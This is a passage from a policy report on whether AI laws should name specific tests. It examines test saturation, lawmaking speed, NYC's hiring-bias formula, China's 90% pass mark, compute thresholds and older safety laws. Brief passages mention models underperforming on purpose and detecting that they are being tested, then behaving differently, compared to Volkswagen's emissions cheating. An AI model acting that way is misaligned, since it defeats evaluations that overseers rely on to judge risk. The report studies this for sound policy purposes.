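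Models keep improving while a new test is being built, though. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* reports an AISI estimate that the length of the hacking operations models can reliably carry out, measured in human working time, doubles about every five months. At that rate, if a range takes five months to build, models will be able to handle operations twice as long by the time it opens. To stay out of reach for another year, the range would have to be about 10 times as long as the operations models could handle when design began (2<sup>17/5</sup> ≈ 10.6). The trend may not continue, and a longer operation isn't always a harder one. Still, the calculation suggests why AISI gained so little time from five months of work.

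### How long laws take

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act came into force in August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models started to apply in August 2025, 52 months after the proposal. The proposal had no chapter on such models, so legislators added these duties later. A test named in the final text would have been at least a year old when developers first had to run it.

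The EU can move faster when it amends a law. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which changed parts of the AI Act, in November 2025, and it came into force in July 2026. Legislators had a strong reason to hurry, because duties on high-risk AI systems would otherwise have started that August. They postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the technical standards companies needed were late. Eight months is quick for European legislation, but postponing a duty is easier than agreeing on a new test.

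California was quicker. A state senator introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The governor vetoed it, but its successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, 23 months after SB 1047 was introduced. SB 53 also requires a state agency to report to the legislature every year on whether key definitions need changing. ARI thinks California could keep such a law current because its legislature passes hundreds of substantial bills a year. Congress, by contrast, can take years to change a law even when most people agree on how.

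A federal law can also take effect long after it passes. The SAFE AI Act has an 18-month delay, so even if its sponsors added a brand-new hacking test and Congress passed the bill the same day, the test would be 18 months old before anyone had to run it. That is more than twice the time between the first completion of The Last Ones and the defeat of Zero Energy.

Regulations can follow a tighter schedule. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the new Under Secretary 180 days to issue rules on developers' frameworks and on the independent verifiers, including minimum requirements for the verifiers' assessments. The framework rules would have to be reviewed at least once a year. The section on rulemaking sets no review date for the verifier rules, which are the most likely to contain a required test. The Under Secretary could update them at any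 time, but would have to publish a draft and take comments first.

Guidance is the fastest to change. NIST's January draft on benchmarks, for example, was open for comment for only 60 days.

### How long a named test would be useful

A simple calculation can combine the two speeds. Suppose that a test is informative for U months after publication, that developers have a legal duty to run it after L months, and that officials replace it every C months with another test that is equally new when they choose it. The share of each cycle in which the required test is informative is:

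max(0, min(U − L, C)) / C

Suppose a test is informative for 18 months. If a statute starts requiring it 12 months into that period and the legislature revises the statute every 36 months, the test is informative for the first 6 months of each cycle, or 17% of the time. If a regulation starts requiring it after 6 months and the agency revises the rule every 12 months, the test is informative for the whole cycle.

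The next table repeats the calculation with values closer to the dates above. It assumes that drafters choose a brand-new test as late as they can, which is when a statute's text becomes final, or when an agency starts to write its rule or publishes its draft guidance. For California, L is the time between the signing of SB 53 and its effective date, and C is the year between the veto of SB 1047 and the signing of SB 53. For the EU, C is the two years between the AI Act's entry into force and the Digital Omnibus's entry into force. The 36 months for Congress and both figures for guidance are assumptions.

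| Where the test is named | L (months) | C (months) | Share if U = 24 | Share if U = 12 | Share if U = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU statute | 12 | 24 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Federal statute with an 18-month delay | 18 | 36 | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| California statute | 3 | 12 | 100% | 75% | 25% |
| Federal regulation on the FRONTIER Act's schedule | 6 | 12 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Guidance | 3 | 6 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

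A general benchmark could plausibly stay useful for 24 months, since more than half of the benchmarks under two years old in Akhtar and colleagues' sample had not reached high saturation. Twelve months roughly fits AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, where the success rate rose from zero to 73% in about a year. Six months is a high estimate for a cyber range in 2026.

By this measure, a fast state legislature does at least as well as a federal agency. The usual assumption that regulations stay current and statutes don't is therefore only partly right, though California might not revise its statute every year. The table also shows that revising more often doesn't help when U is no larger than L. The test is then already out of date when the duty begins, so the share is zero however small C is. For hacking tests, an agency would gain more from cutting the delay before a new test becomes compulsory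 than from holding more reviews.

The formula assumes that a test stays fully informative and then stops being informative all at once, whereas real tests lose their value gradually. It also assumes that a better test is always ready, but faster lawmaking can't help if no harder test is available. For the newest OpenAI models, Zero Energy had a useful life of zero as a rule-out test, so every entry in its column would be 0%, including the one for guidance.

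### What a saturated test does to a law

The share of the cycle in which a test is informative doesn't measure how much damage the test would do during the rest of it. Opponents of named tests need to show that an outdated requirement is worse than none, and whether it is depends on how the law uses the test results.

A rule-out test clears a model that fails it. Once all the leading models succeed, the test can no longer clear any of them, but their success may still be a good reason for stronger safeguards. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the company's Critical level for cyber ability. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI strengthened the model's safeguards and reported that, in its own tests of attempts to get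 round them, the model refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company later rated the model as Critical, and AISI's results on Zero Energy supported the rating. OpenAI was right to act on evaluations that could not settle whether the model had reached that level.

Akhtar and colleagues also point out that saturation can be a good sign about a test. If the test is valid, near-perfect scores mean that models have mastered the task. This is useful to know when the test measures a dangerous capability. If a government knows that every leading model can attack weakly defended networks, it has grounds to require safeguards on all of those models, and to tell companies to improve their defences, without repeating the test for each release.

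If a law blocks the release of models that score high on a test, it becomes too strict once the test is saturated. Suppose that in April 2026 a legislature had banned any model that could complete The Last Ones. The ban would have covered models from two companies by mid-May and would probably cover every leading model by now. It would apply even to models with excellent safeguards, because AISI runs its ranges with safeguards off. People who want AI development to slow down might welcome this, but it would have happened because the test was easy, not because the legislature chose it.

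The same test could make a law too weak if passing it triggered the highest level of protection. A model that barely managed The Last Ones would need the same safeguards as one that could also break into Zero Energy. The problem is worse for tests on which a high score is reassuring. If a law required models to refuse 90% of a fixed set of harmful requests, GPT-6 Astra's 91.5% would comply, provided the set matched OpenAI's. Attackers would keep inventing new ways to phrase their requests, but the company would have no legal reason to defend against them.

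If the law only requires developers to run the test and publish the score, saturation mostly makes the result uninformative. When every company reports 97 on the Pipette Test, readers learn little about how the models differ. The waste is small for a cheap test like Zero Energy, where twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost come to about $2,000. The waste would be much larger for a laboratory trial like the 2025 one, which cost $1.9 million.

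Waiting for tests that last is also risky. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench poor policies if they act early and leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Requiring developers to run a named test and report the result is one of the safer ways to act early, because an outdated score would not block a safe model or clear a dangerous one. The case for keeping a test out of statute is much stronger when the score decides whether a company may release its model, especially if only Congress can change the test.

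## Where has a law fixed an AI metric, and how has it aged?

New York City has set a formula for measuring bias in hiring software, and China has set a pass mark for the output of AI services. The European Union and California have each set an amount of computing power above which their frontier rules apply. None of these measures catastrophic risk, but they give some idea of what happens to an AI metric once officials have written it down.

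### New York City's hiring formula

Local Law 144 forbids employers in New York City to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The city council passed it in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. The law itself requires the audit, while a city regulation sets out the calculation. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines an impact ratio for each group of applicants:

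impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

In the department's example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women. The selection rates are 48.0% and 47.0%, so the women's impact ratio is 47.0% / 48.0%, or 0.979. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and for each combination of race and sex, and the employer publishes the results.

The ratio comes from older employment law. American regulators generally treat a value below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a convention known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 uses the ratio but sets no minimum, so it is at the second degree of specification. In another of the department's examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33. An employer who published that figure could keep using the tool under Local Law 144, although other discrimination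 laws might forbid it.

The department changed one of its metrics before the law took effect. For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the first draft of the rule, from September 2022, required comparing the average scores of different groups. The second draft, three months later, required comparing the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants, and the final rule kept that metric.

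Filippi, Zannone and colleagues showed in *Local Law 144* (2023) that both versions can miss bias. Suppose two groups of applicants have bell-shaped scores that both average 50, but the standard deviation is 5 in one group and 15 in the other. Half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But an employer who interviews only applicants scoring above 60 would interview about 2% of the first group and 25% of the second, a ratio of 0.09.

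Filippi and colleagues also checked ten scoring models from a real recruitment company, with data on 77,460 candidates. In three of 20 comparisons by sex or ethnicity, the ratio was below 0.8 at the company's actual cut-off but not at the median. They work for Holistic AI, which sells bias audits, and they proposed their own metrics. But anyone can check the arithmetic, and the problem is basic, because the rule measures bias at the median score, which the employer may not use as its cut-off.

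Missing data can distort the ratio further. In the department's first example, Black applicants have an impact ratio of 0.84, but the calculation leaves out 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. If all 250 were Black and the tool had rejected every one of them, the ratio would fall to 0.51. That assumption is extreme, but missing data is common. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers 116 audits, 83% of which lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the audits that gave the number missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption, and 28% if the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest.

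Even this simple formula left auditors many choices. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors may leave out some periods of past data if they disclose the omission, and that the rules don't specify whether to audit the tool alone or the whole hiring process. The official formula, used correctly, cannot produce a ratio above 1, but Gerchick and colleagues found such ratios in 54% of audits. Some audits used invented applicants with randomly generated scores.

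### Why so few employers published an audit

Most employers never published a result, so the quality of the formula made little difference to them. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students looked for audits from 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants.

The other employers may not have broken the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies can therefore use identical software and have different duties, and each company judges for itself whether it is covered. Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts and concluded in *Auditing Work* that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition until most companies considered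 their tools exempt. The law also does not cover bias against older or disabled applicants.

An employer with a poor ratio has a good reason not to publish it, since doing so could invite a discrimination case under federal law. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for a year of non-compliance at $547,500, and note that a discrimination case can cost much more. Nearly all the ratios they found were above 0.8, which may mean that employers with worse results didn't publish them.

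The city did little to find out. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

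The formula hasn't changed since 2023, and it hasn't gone out of date as a hacking test does. It compares outcomes for groups of people, so it remains just as informative when hiring tools become more capable. It has flaws, but the department could correct them by changing its own rule, without a vote of the city council. The law failed mainly because employers could decide that it didn't apply to them and the city rarely checked. In the study, 373 employers published no audits, and a better formula would not have changed that.

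### China's 90% pass mark

China has come closer to the first degree of specification, with a required test and a pass mark, but in technical standards instead of a statute. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, SAC/TC260, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, also known as TC260-003. It lists 31 types of risk in AI training data and output. Some, such as copyright infringement and leaks of personal information, are familiar in other countries. Others concern what a service may say about China's political system and history.

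In April 2025 China's State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration issued *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), a national standard based on this document. The standard took effect that November and requires that at least 90% of a model's sampled output contain none of the 31 types of risk.

If an assessor samples 1,000 answers, the clause allows up to 100 to contain a listed risk. It treats every type of risk alike and sets no separate minimum for each. If the test questions were spread evenly over the 31 types, a model could fail every question about three of them and still score 90.3% if it made no other mistakes. A regulator worried about one very serious danger would learn little from the overall score.

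A model could also get a perfect score by refusing to answer anything. The national standard guards against this by requiring services to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others. That clause gives no numbers, but according to a guide from Tech Jacks Solutions, the standard calls for a bank of at least 500 questions the model should refuse and another of at least 500 legitimate questions. The assessor draws 300 from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample (285 questions) and no more than 5% of the second (15 questions). These figures are less certain than the 90% pass mark because they come from a commercial guide. The design is sensible, though, since a model that refused everything or answered everything would fail.

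### What legal force the Chinese numbers have

*GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) is catalogued as a recommended standard, but a provider that ignored the numbers would probably have trouble registering its service in China. The country's Interim Measures on generative AI require some providers to carry out a security assessment and register their services with the authorities, a process called filing. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes TC260-003 as setting a clear standard for that assessment. Under TC260-003, companies are to follow its assessment method when they file, and to submit a report. By its own description, the 2025 standard also supports filing, testing and evaluation.

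*Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says it is unclear how closely Chinese companies will follow the standards as they rush to develop new models. Several of those companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, helped to draft the 2025 standard, so they almost certainly knew about it.

The standards bodies took only 14 months to turn the committee's document, TC260-003, into a national standard, but they left important parts alone. Both versions list 31 types of risk and forbid companies to train on any data source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". The largest change was to the status of the test methods. TC260-003 had a chapter of assessment requirements, while the 2025 standard puts its methods in an appendix marked "for reference". The pass mark is in the main text,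 so it is now more firmly fixed than the test methods.

This arrangement helps the pass mark last. The standard suggests that companies keep updating their banks of test questions, so the test can cover new kinds of harmful request without a change to the 90% mark. But the same score can then mean different things from one year or one company to the next, depending on how hard the questions are.

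Officials have therefore updated part of China's metric and chosen to keep the rest, which they could have changed without a legislature. It's harder to say whether the test reduces harm. The test also provides little information about the dangers that frontier laws address. TC260-003 included an instruction for providers to watch for AI that deceives people, copies itself or helps to make biological weapons, but attached no score to it.

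### Why laws count computing power

Computing thresholds decide which models a law covers before anyone has tested what those models can do. The usual measure is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and a model can't lower it by performing badly on purpose.

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in the strictest category if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. California's SB 53 and the July text of the FRONTIER Act set the threshold ten times as high, at 10<sup>26</sup>. The FRONTIER text requires developers to count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run.

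A fixed threshold can come to cover too many models or too few. More companies can afford to cross it as hardware gets cheaper, so the law may start to cover models that have become ordinary. It may also start to miss dangerous models, because better training methods let developers build an equally capable model with fewer operations. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank that broadly supports SB 53, warns of the second problem. It says that the efficiency of training methods has often doubled every 16 months.

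At that rate, the number of operations needed to match a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations at the start is:

C = 10<sup>26</sup> × 2<sup>−t/16</sup>

where t is the number of months that have passed. After three years, C is about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>. After 53 months it is 10<sup>25</sup>. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so by the middle of 2030 a developer could match a model that only just crossed California's line with a tenth of the computing. If efficiency doubled every eight months instead, this would happen in the spring of 2028. The calculation is rough, because progress is uneven and a model's dangerous abilities may not follow its general ability.

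Improvements made after training widen the gap. In many of the cases that Davidson and colleagues examined, better elicitation improved performance on a task as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. On such tasks, a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations could perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, but its training compute would still be well below California's threshold.

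A legislature could use another proxy, such as spending. Reason Foundation notes that a Michigan bill covers companies that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. Spending thresholds go out of date too, since inflation brings in more companies and cheaper training lets others out.

### Who can move the threshold

| Law or bill | Threshold (operations) | Who can change it without new legislation | Direction |
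|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Up or down |
| California SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Nobody | – |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | 10<sup>26</sup> | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Up only |

The EU has the most flexible arrangement. The Commission can change the threshold as technology develops, and can place a model that falls below it in the strictest category. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it doesn't belong in that category.

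An earlier version of California's law would have let the state's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Legislators removed that power in response to opponents' concerns and replaced it with the annual report on the law's definitions. The Department of Technology must deliver the first report by 1 January 2027, and only the legislature can act on it.

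The July FRONTIER text, from the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the Under Secretary to set the threshold where it best captures the models that pose a catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware. But the Under Secretary could only "increase" the threshold. A review of whether an increase is warranted would be due at least every two years, and any new figure would take at least 180 days to apply. If better training methods made models at 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations dangerous, the agency could identify the problem but would need Congress to lower the threshold.

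The same one-way rule applies to the bill's financial thresholds. The strongest duty, review by a licensed verifier, would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A company that built a dangerous model cheaply could avoid that review even if the model exceeded the computing threshold.

There is a reasonable case for letting an agency raise a threshold but not lower it. This protects small companies from new duties as computing gets cheaper, and it stops officials from extending their own authority. But a threshold that is too high can leave a dangerous model outside the law altogether, which is worse than making some harmless developers do paperwork because the threshold is too low.

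Of the metrics considered here, computing power is the most likely to go out of date because of progress in AI itself. This is still mostly a forecast, since SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. There is already some pressure to lower the threshold. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal uses 10<sup>25</sup>, along with revenue and spending tests. If California's threshold stays fixed, that will be partly because computing power is a proxy and partly because the legislature reserved for itself the power to change it.

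## What happened when older safety laws named a test?

The AI metrics now in law are only a few years old, too new to show how a legislature treats a test that has stopped working. American laws on cars, appliances, medicines and food are decades old. Some of them specified a test, while others specified a kind of evidence or the result that leads to a ban.

### Fuel economy and the test from 1975

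In December 1975, after the oil crisis, Congress passed an energy act that required each carmaker's new cars to average at least a set number of miles per gallon (mpg) and restricted how officials could measure that average. The U.S. Code's *Calculation of average fuel economy* requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to test passenger cars by the procedures it used for model year 1975, or by "procedures that give comparable results". City driving counts for 55% of the result and highway driving for 45%.

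The tests run a car on rollers in a laboratory at a mild temperature, with the air conditioning off and a top speed of 60 mph. According to DieselNet's *USA*, a guide to American vehicle rules, the results matched real driving reasonably well when the standards began but are now overestimates. EPA (2026) accepts that the tests required by law "no longer accurately reflect real-world driving".

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets the fuel economy standards, expected its 2022 rule to require an average of about 49 mpg for model year 2026. But NHTSA (2022) noted that fuel economy on the road is generally 20–30% below the required figure, which would make it 34 to 39 mpg.

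The Act exempts the labels on car windows from the 1975 procedures, so EPA has been able to improve the label figures. Starting with the 1985 model year, it cut them by fixed percentages. From 2008 it based them on five tests, which add faster driving, harder acceleration, air conditioning and cold weather. The official figure on a car's label is therefore lower than the one the regulator uses for the same car.

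EPA also uses the five tests to estimate the real-world average for all new vehicles, counting highway driving as 57% of the total. This change raises mileage figures. For example, a car that gets 30 mpg in the city and 40 on the highway averages 33.8 mpg with the 1975 weights and 35.0 with the newer ones. The gap between the two official figures therefore comes from the driving conditions in the tests, and updating the weights alone would widen it.

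The phrase "comparable results" keeps the old test in place. EPA may update the procedure for passenger cars only if the new version gives much the same results as the old one, and a realistic test would give different ones. Congress has not changed this restriction in 51 years.

The harm has been smaller than the gap suggests, because NHTSA can compensate by requiring a higher number. If the gap is 25%, a standard of 49 mpg on the old test is about as demanding as one of 37 mpg on a realistic test. Governments have also changed the required number repeatedly. NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2025) proposed weaker standards that would reach about 34.5 mpg in model year 2031. Chemnick's *Final CAFE redo coming soon* (2026) reports that the final version had cleared White House review by August 2026. Those changes probably affect fuel use more than the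 choice of test does.

The old test distorts carmakers' incentives. A more efficient air conditioner saves fuel on the road but doesn't improve a car's test score, because the test is run with the air conditioning off. Regulators have had to add credits for such technology, which makes the compliance figure even harder to interpret.

### Appliance tests under the same Act

The 1975 Act also set up federal tests for household appliances but let officials change them. The U.S. Code's *Test procedures* requires each test to measure energy or water use over a "representative average use cycle" without being unduly burdensome to run. The Department of Energy can amend a test that no longer meets these requirements, and anyone may petition for an amendment. The department has replaced its test for clothes washers several times since the 1990s.

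At first the department could leave a test unchanged indefinitely. In 2007 Congress required it to review every test at least once every seven years. After each review, the department must either amend the test or publish a decision not to.

The statute itself names some of these tests. For showerheads and taps, it names ASME A112.18.1M, an engineering society's 1989 test. If the society revises the test and the national standards institute approves the revision, the department must adopt the new version unless it finds that doing so would make the test unrepresentative or too burdensome.

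U.S. Code (2021) defines an appliance's efficiency standard by reference to the official test, so a new test could suddenly make a product legal or illegal. Under the statute, the department prevents this by using the new test to measure a sample of products that only just meet the old standard. Their average result becomes the new standard.

For example, suppose a type of refrigerator may use at most 500 units of energy a year. Three models that only just comply under the old test use 540, 550 and 560 units on a new test that includes opening the door. The new limit would be their average, 550. The test would be more realistic, but the standard would be no stricter or looser. A similar rule for cars would have let EPA adopt its five tests and convert the 49 mpg standard to match.

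Manufacturers may advertise an efficiency figure only if it comes from the official test. This prevents a company from choosing whichever test makes its product look best, which is the main worry about letting AI developers pick their own tests.

Agencies can miss deadlines even when a statute sets them. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Department of Energy had missed all 34 of the deadlines it examined for setting efficiency standards. It also cited a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that delays for four types of product would cost the country at least $28 billion in lost energy savings by 2030. Those deadlines were for the standards, not the tests, but the department is responsible for both.

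### Animal tests for new drugs

From 1962, American drug law called for "preclinical tests (including tests on animals)" before a company tried a new drug on people. The law specified the kind of evidence but left the details, such as the species, dose and number of animals, to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

The U.S. Senate's *FDA Modernization Act 2.0*, enacted in December 2022, replaced those words with "nonclinical tests" after 60 years. The new term covers animal studies as well as computer models, tests on cells, and organ chips, which are small devices lined with living cells to imitate an organ.

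More than two years later, many of the FDA's own regulations still required animal tests, according to the Office of Senator Booker's *Booker, Colleagues Reintroduce FDA Modernization Act 3.0*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FDA Modernization Act 3.0* (2026) would give the agency a year to bring them into line. The House passed it on 20 July 2026, after the Senate had approved the same language, as Rise for Animals' *Animals Win as FDA Modernization Act 3.0 Advances in House* (2026) reported. Two months after the House vote, FDA (2026) announced a rule replacing "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" in its regulations.

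The agency took 45 months to catch up with the statute, even though it could change its rules much more easily than Congress could change a law.

The old wording was expensive and harmed animals. Nexithon Technologies' *FDA Renamed 'Animal' Out of the Rulebook. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) cites FDA figures of 144 primates for a typical antibody drug, at up to $50,000 each. That comes to as much as $7.2 million per drug.

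It is harder to show that the wording kept better tests out of use. A campaign page for the 3.0 bill quotes the FDA as saying that over 90% of drugs that seem safe and effective in animals never win approval. This figure doesn't support the campaigners' conclusion that animal tests are wrong nine times out of ten, because it covers only drugs that passed the tests and leaves out every dangerous drug that the tests stopped. And some of the drugs failed because they didn't work in people, which a safety test isn't meant to predict.

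The replacements are still unproven for many uses. In a study of 27 drugs, one company's liver chip identified 87% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones, but by October 2026 the FDA had not yet formally qualified it. The FDA's September rule did not change the agency's standards of evidence, and separate draft guidance it issued this year explains how companies should validate non-animal methods. For most of the 60 years, there was probably no good alternative for the statute to exclude.

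### The Delaney Clause and the meaning of zero

In 1958 Congress barred the FDA from approving any food additive "found to induce cancer" in people or animals. The rule, known as the Delaney Clause after the congressman who championed it, allowed any appropriate test rather than naming one. A positive result required a ban, however small the risk.

The rule was easier to defend in 1958, when scientists knew of few chemicals that caused cancer and had no reliable way to work out a safe dose. A flat ban also protected the FDA from pressure by companies that wanted it to accept a little risk.

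Two kinds of measurement then improved. Laboratories tested many more chemicals on animals, usually at very high doses because a small effect is easy to miss in a small group of animals. If a chemical gives cancer to 2% of rats, a test on 50 rats has a 36% chance of producing no tumours (0.98<sup>50</sup>). But a very high dose can cause tumours in ways that an ordinary dose would not.

Chemists also learned to detect much smaller traces in food, typically a few parts per million in the 1950s and often parts per billion by the 1980s. When the legal limit is zero, the limit in practice is the smallest amount a laboratory can find, so the law became about a thousand times stricter without Congress voting to change it.

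Courts refused to exempt negligible risks from the clause. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the FDA could not approve a dye, Orange No. 17, under a similar clause for colourings, although the agency put the lifetime cancer risk at no more than one in 19 billion. In 1992 another court stopped the EPA from ignoring negligible risks from pesticides in processed food.

The clause had perverse effects on pesticides. It applied when processing concentrated a residue above the limit for the raw crop, so a pesticide could be legal on fresh tomatoes but illegal in ketchup. The clause could also keep a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk off the market while an older, more dangerous one stayed in use. In 1987 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, called this the "Delaney paradox".

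Congress took pesticide residues out of the clause in 1996, 38 years after passing it. The new standard required a "reasonable certainty" of no harm from a person's total exposure, with extra protection for children. It was less exact than zero, but EPA could apply it sensibly as detection improved.

Congress acted much sooner on saccharin. The FDA announced in March 1977 that it would ban the sweetener, after a Canadian study found bladder tumours in rats. Millions of people bought diet drinks, and Congress suspended the ban that November and required a warning label instead. It dropped the label in 2000, after scientists concluded that the process by which saccharin causes tumours in rats does not occur in people.

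The clause still covers other additives. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of the dye Red No. 3 because it caused tumours in male rats, though the agency said the dye does not cause cancer in the same way in humans. A law that banned every AI model that gave "any" help with a biological weapon could create a similar problem. With better elicitation and larger trials, testers would detect ever smaller amounts of help, and the ban would spread to models that added almost nothing to what a search engine offers.

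### Crash tests before and after they became compulsory

The US vehicle safety act of 1966 told officials to write safety standards in objective terms but did not name a crash test. A federal appeals court enforced the requirement for objective terms in 1972. NHTSA, the safety regulator, had issued a rule requiring cars to protect a test dummy in a crash without anyone fastening a seat belt. The court sent the rule back because the agency had described the dummy too loosely for different laboratories to get consistent results. NHTSA published a detailed specification for the dummy the following year.

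The agency then began to crash cars into a barrier at 35 mph and publish the results, starting with 1979 models, but no car had to pass. A compulsory dummy test, at 30 mph, began to apply only with the 1987 models. By then, carmakers had been competing on the harder test for eight years.

Researchers could check crash-test scores against real accidents. Charles Kahane, an analyst at NHTSA, reported in 1994 that when two cars collided head-on, the belted driver of the car with the better score was about 20–25% less likely to die. Tests for AI catastrophes lack this predictive validity.

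The compulsory test also did harm. Cars had to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man, which encouraged carmakers to fit powerful airbags. Some of these killed children and small adults in minor crashes. NHTSA estimated that airbags caused more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008, mostly in vehicles built before 1998, although they saved thousands of lives in the same period. The agency allowed weaker airbags from 1997, and in 2000 it added dummies representing small women and children. It could correct the test within a few years because accident investigators could see which people the airbags were killing.

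Public ratings went out of date too, but the organisations that ran them could easily replace them. By the late 2000s nearly every new car earned four or five stars from NHTSA in frontal crashes, so the agency made the stars harder to earn. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, introduced a test in which only the front corner of the car hits the barrier. Eight of the first 11 luxury and near-luxury cars did badly. Carmakers redesigned their vehicles to do better on the test, although the law has never required it.

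Those carmakers responded to buyers who wanted to protect themselves and their families. An AI model's ability to help someone make a weapon endangers strangers, so a bad score is much less likely to put customers off. Publishing scores may therefore improve AI models less than it improved cars.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Maturity of the measurement | Layer of law | Duty to review | Who gained from keeping the old test | Time to correction |
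|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel economy | High, but for 1975 driving conditions | Statute | None | Carmakers, unless NHTSA raised the standard to compensate | None after 51 years |
| Appliances | High | Statute, with changes by the agency | Every seven years since 2007 | Makers of products that did better on the old test | Continuing revision |
| Animal tests | Moderate, with few proven alternatives | Statute and regulation | None | Sellers of laboratory animals and animal studies | 60 years for the statute, nearly four more for the regulations |
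| Delaney Clause | Low for human risk, with detection improving fast | Statute | None | Makers of older pesticides | 38 years for pesticides |
| Crash tests | High once dummies were consistent | Regulation, with public ratings alongside | No fixed schedule in the 1966 act | Makers of cars designed around the old test | About four to seven years for airbags |

The fuel economy and appliance tests make the fairest comparison, because both measure energy use and both began with the same Act of Congress. Only the fuel economy test froze. From 1975, Congress let officials change what the appliance tests measured but told EPA to keep passenger-car results comparable to those from the 1975 test. The layer of law can't explain the different outcomes, and the seven-year review can't fully explain them, since it was added only in 2007.

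Allowing an agency to change a test is not enough if the agency has no reason to do so. The FDA's 45-month delay is the clearest example, and requiring a review by a deadline is a reasonable remedy. Rise for Animals' *FDA Wants to Drop “Animal” from Its Rules. Let’s Lock It In* (2026) still calls on Congress to pass the 3.0 bill, even though the FDA has now acted.

Laws could name a test more safely when measurement in the field was mature, because officials could tell when the test was wrong. Anyone can compare a car's official fuel economy with what it uses on the road. But a cancer risk of one in 19 billion was too small to observe directly, so the argument over the Delaney Clause was about how to treat a model's estimate.

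How quickly a flawed test was corrected also depended on whom it hurt. Saccharin had millions of users and an industry behind it, and Congress acted in eight months. Drivers lose little from an unrealistic compliance test, because the window label gives them a better figure, and they have never pressed hard for a change. An outdated AI test that blocked a profitable model would probably get Congress's attention quickly, but one that let dangerous models through could last much longer, because the people at risk wouldn't know it was failing. These five cases are well known and not a representative sample, but this difference is a reason to worry more about named tests that are too easy than about ones that are too strict.

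### How AI differs

A seven-year review suits cars and refrigerators, whose basic workings stay the same for decades, but AI changes much faster. If an AI test stayed informative for 24 months and became compulsory after six, it would be informative for only 21% of a seven-year cycle, by the formula used earlier for the useful life of a named test. If it stayed informative for 12 months, the share would be 7%.

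The appliance law's method of carrying a pass mark over to a new test could still be useful. Suppose the Pipette Test has a limit of 30, and three models that scored close to 30 get 18, 22 and 26 on its successor. The new limit would be the average of those scores, 22. A regulator could do this in weeks if developers kept their older models available. But the method would need models that scored close to the original limit, and it carries over any mistake in that limit. AI also lacks a long-established body like the one that revises the shower test, although researchers have proposed a benchmarking consortium.

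An AI model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, even if no one at the company intended it to. A refrigerator can't do this, and a car can only if its maker programs it to, as Volkswagen did to cheat on diesel emissions tests. Publishing every detail of a test helped NHTSA satisfy the court's demand for consistent results, but doing the same for AI could make the results less trustworthy.

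Regulators also have no accident record for the worst AI risks, so a flaw in an AI test, like the one in NHTSA's airbag test, might stay hidden until an attack unless outside reviewers were allowed to challenge the test itself.

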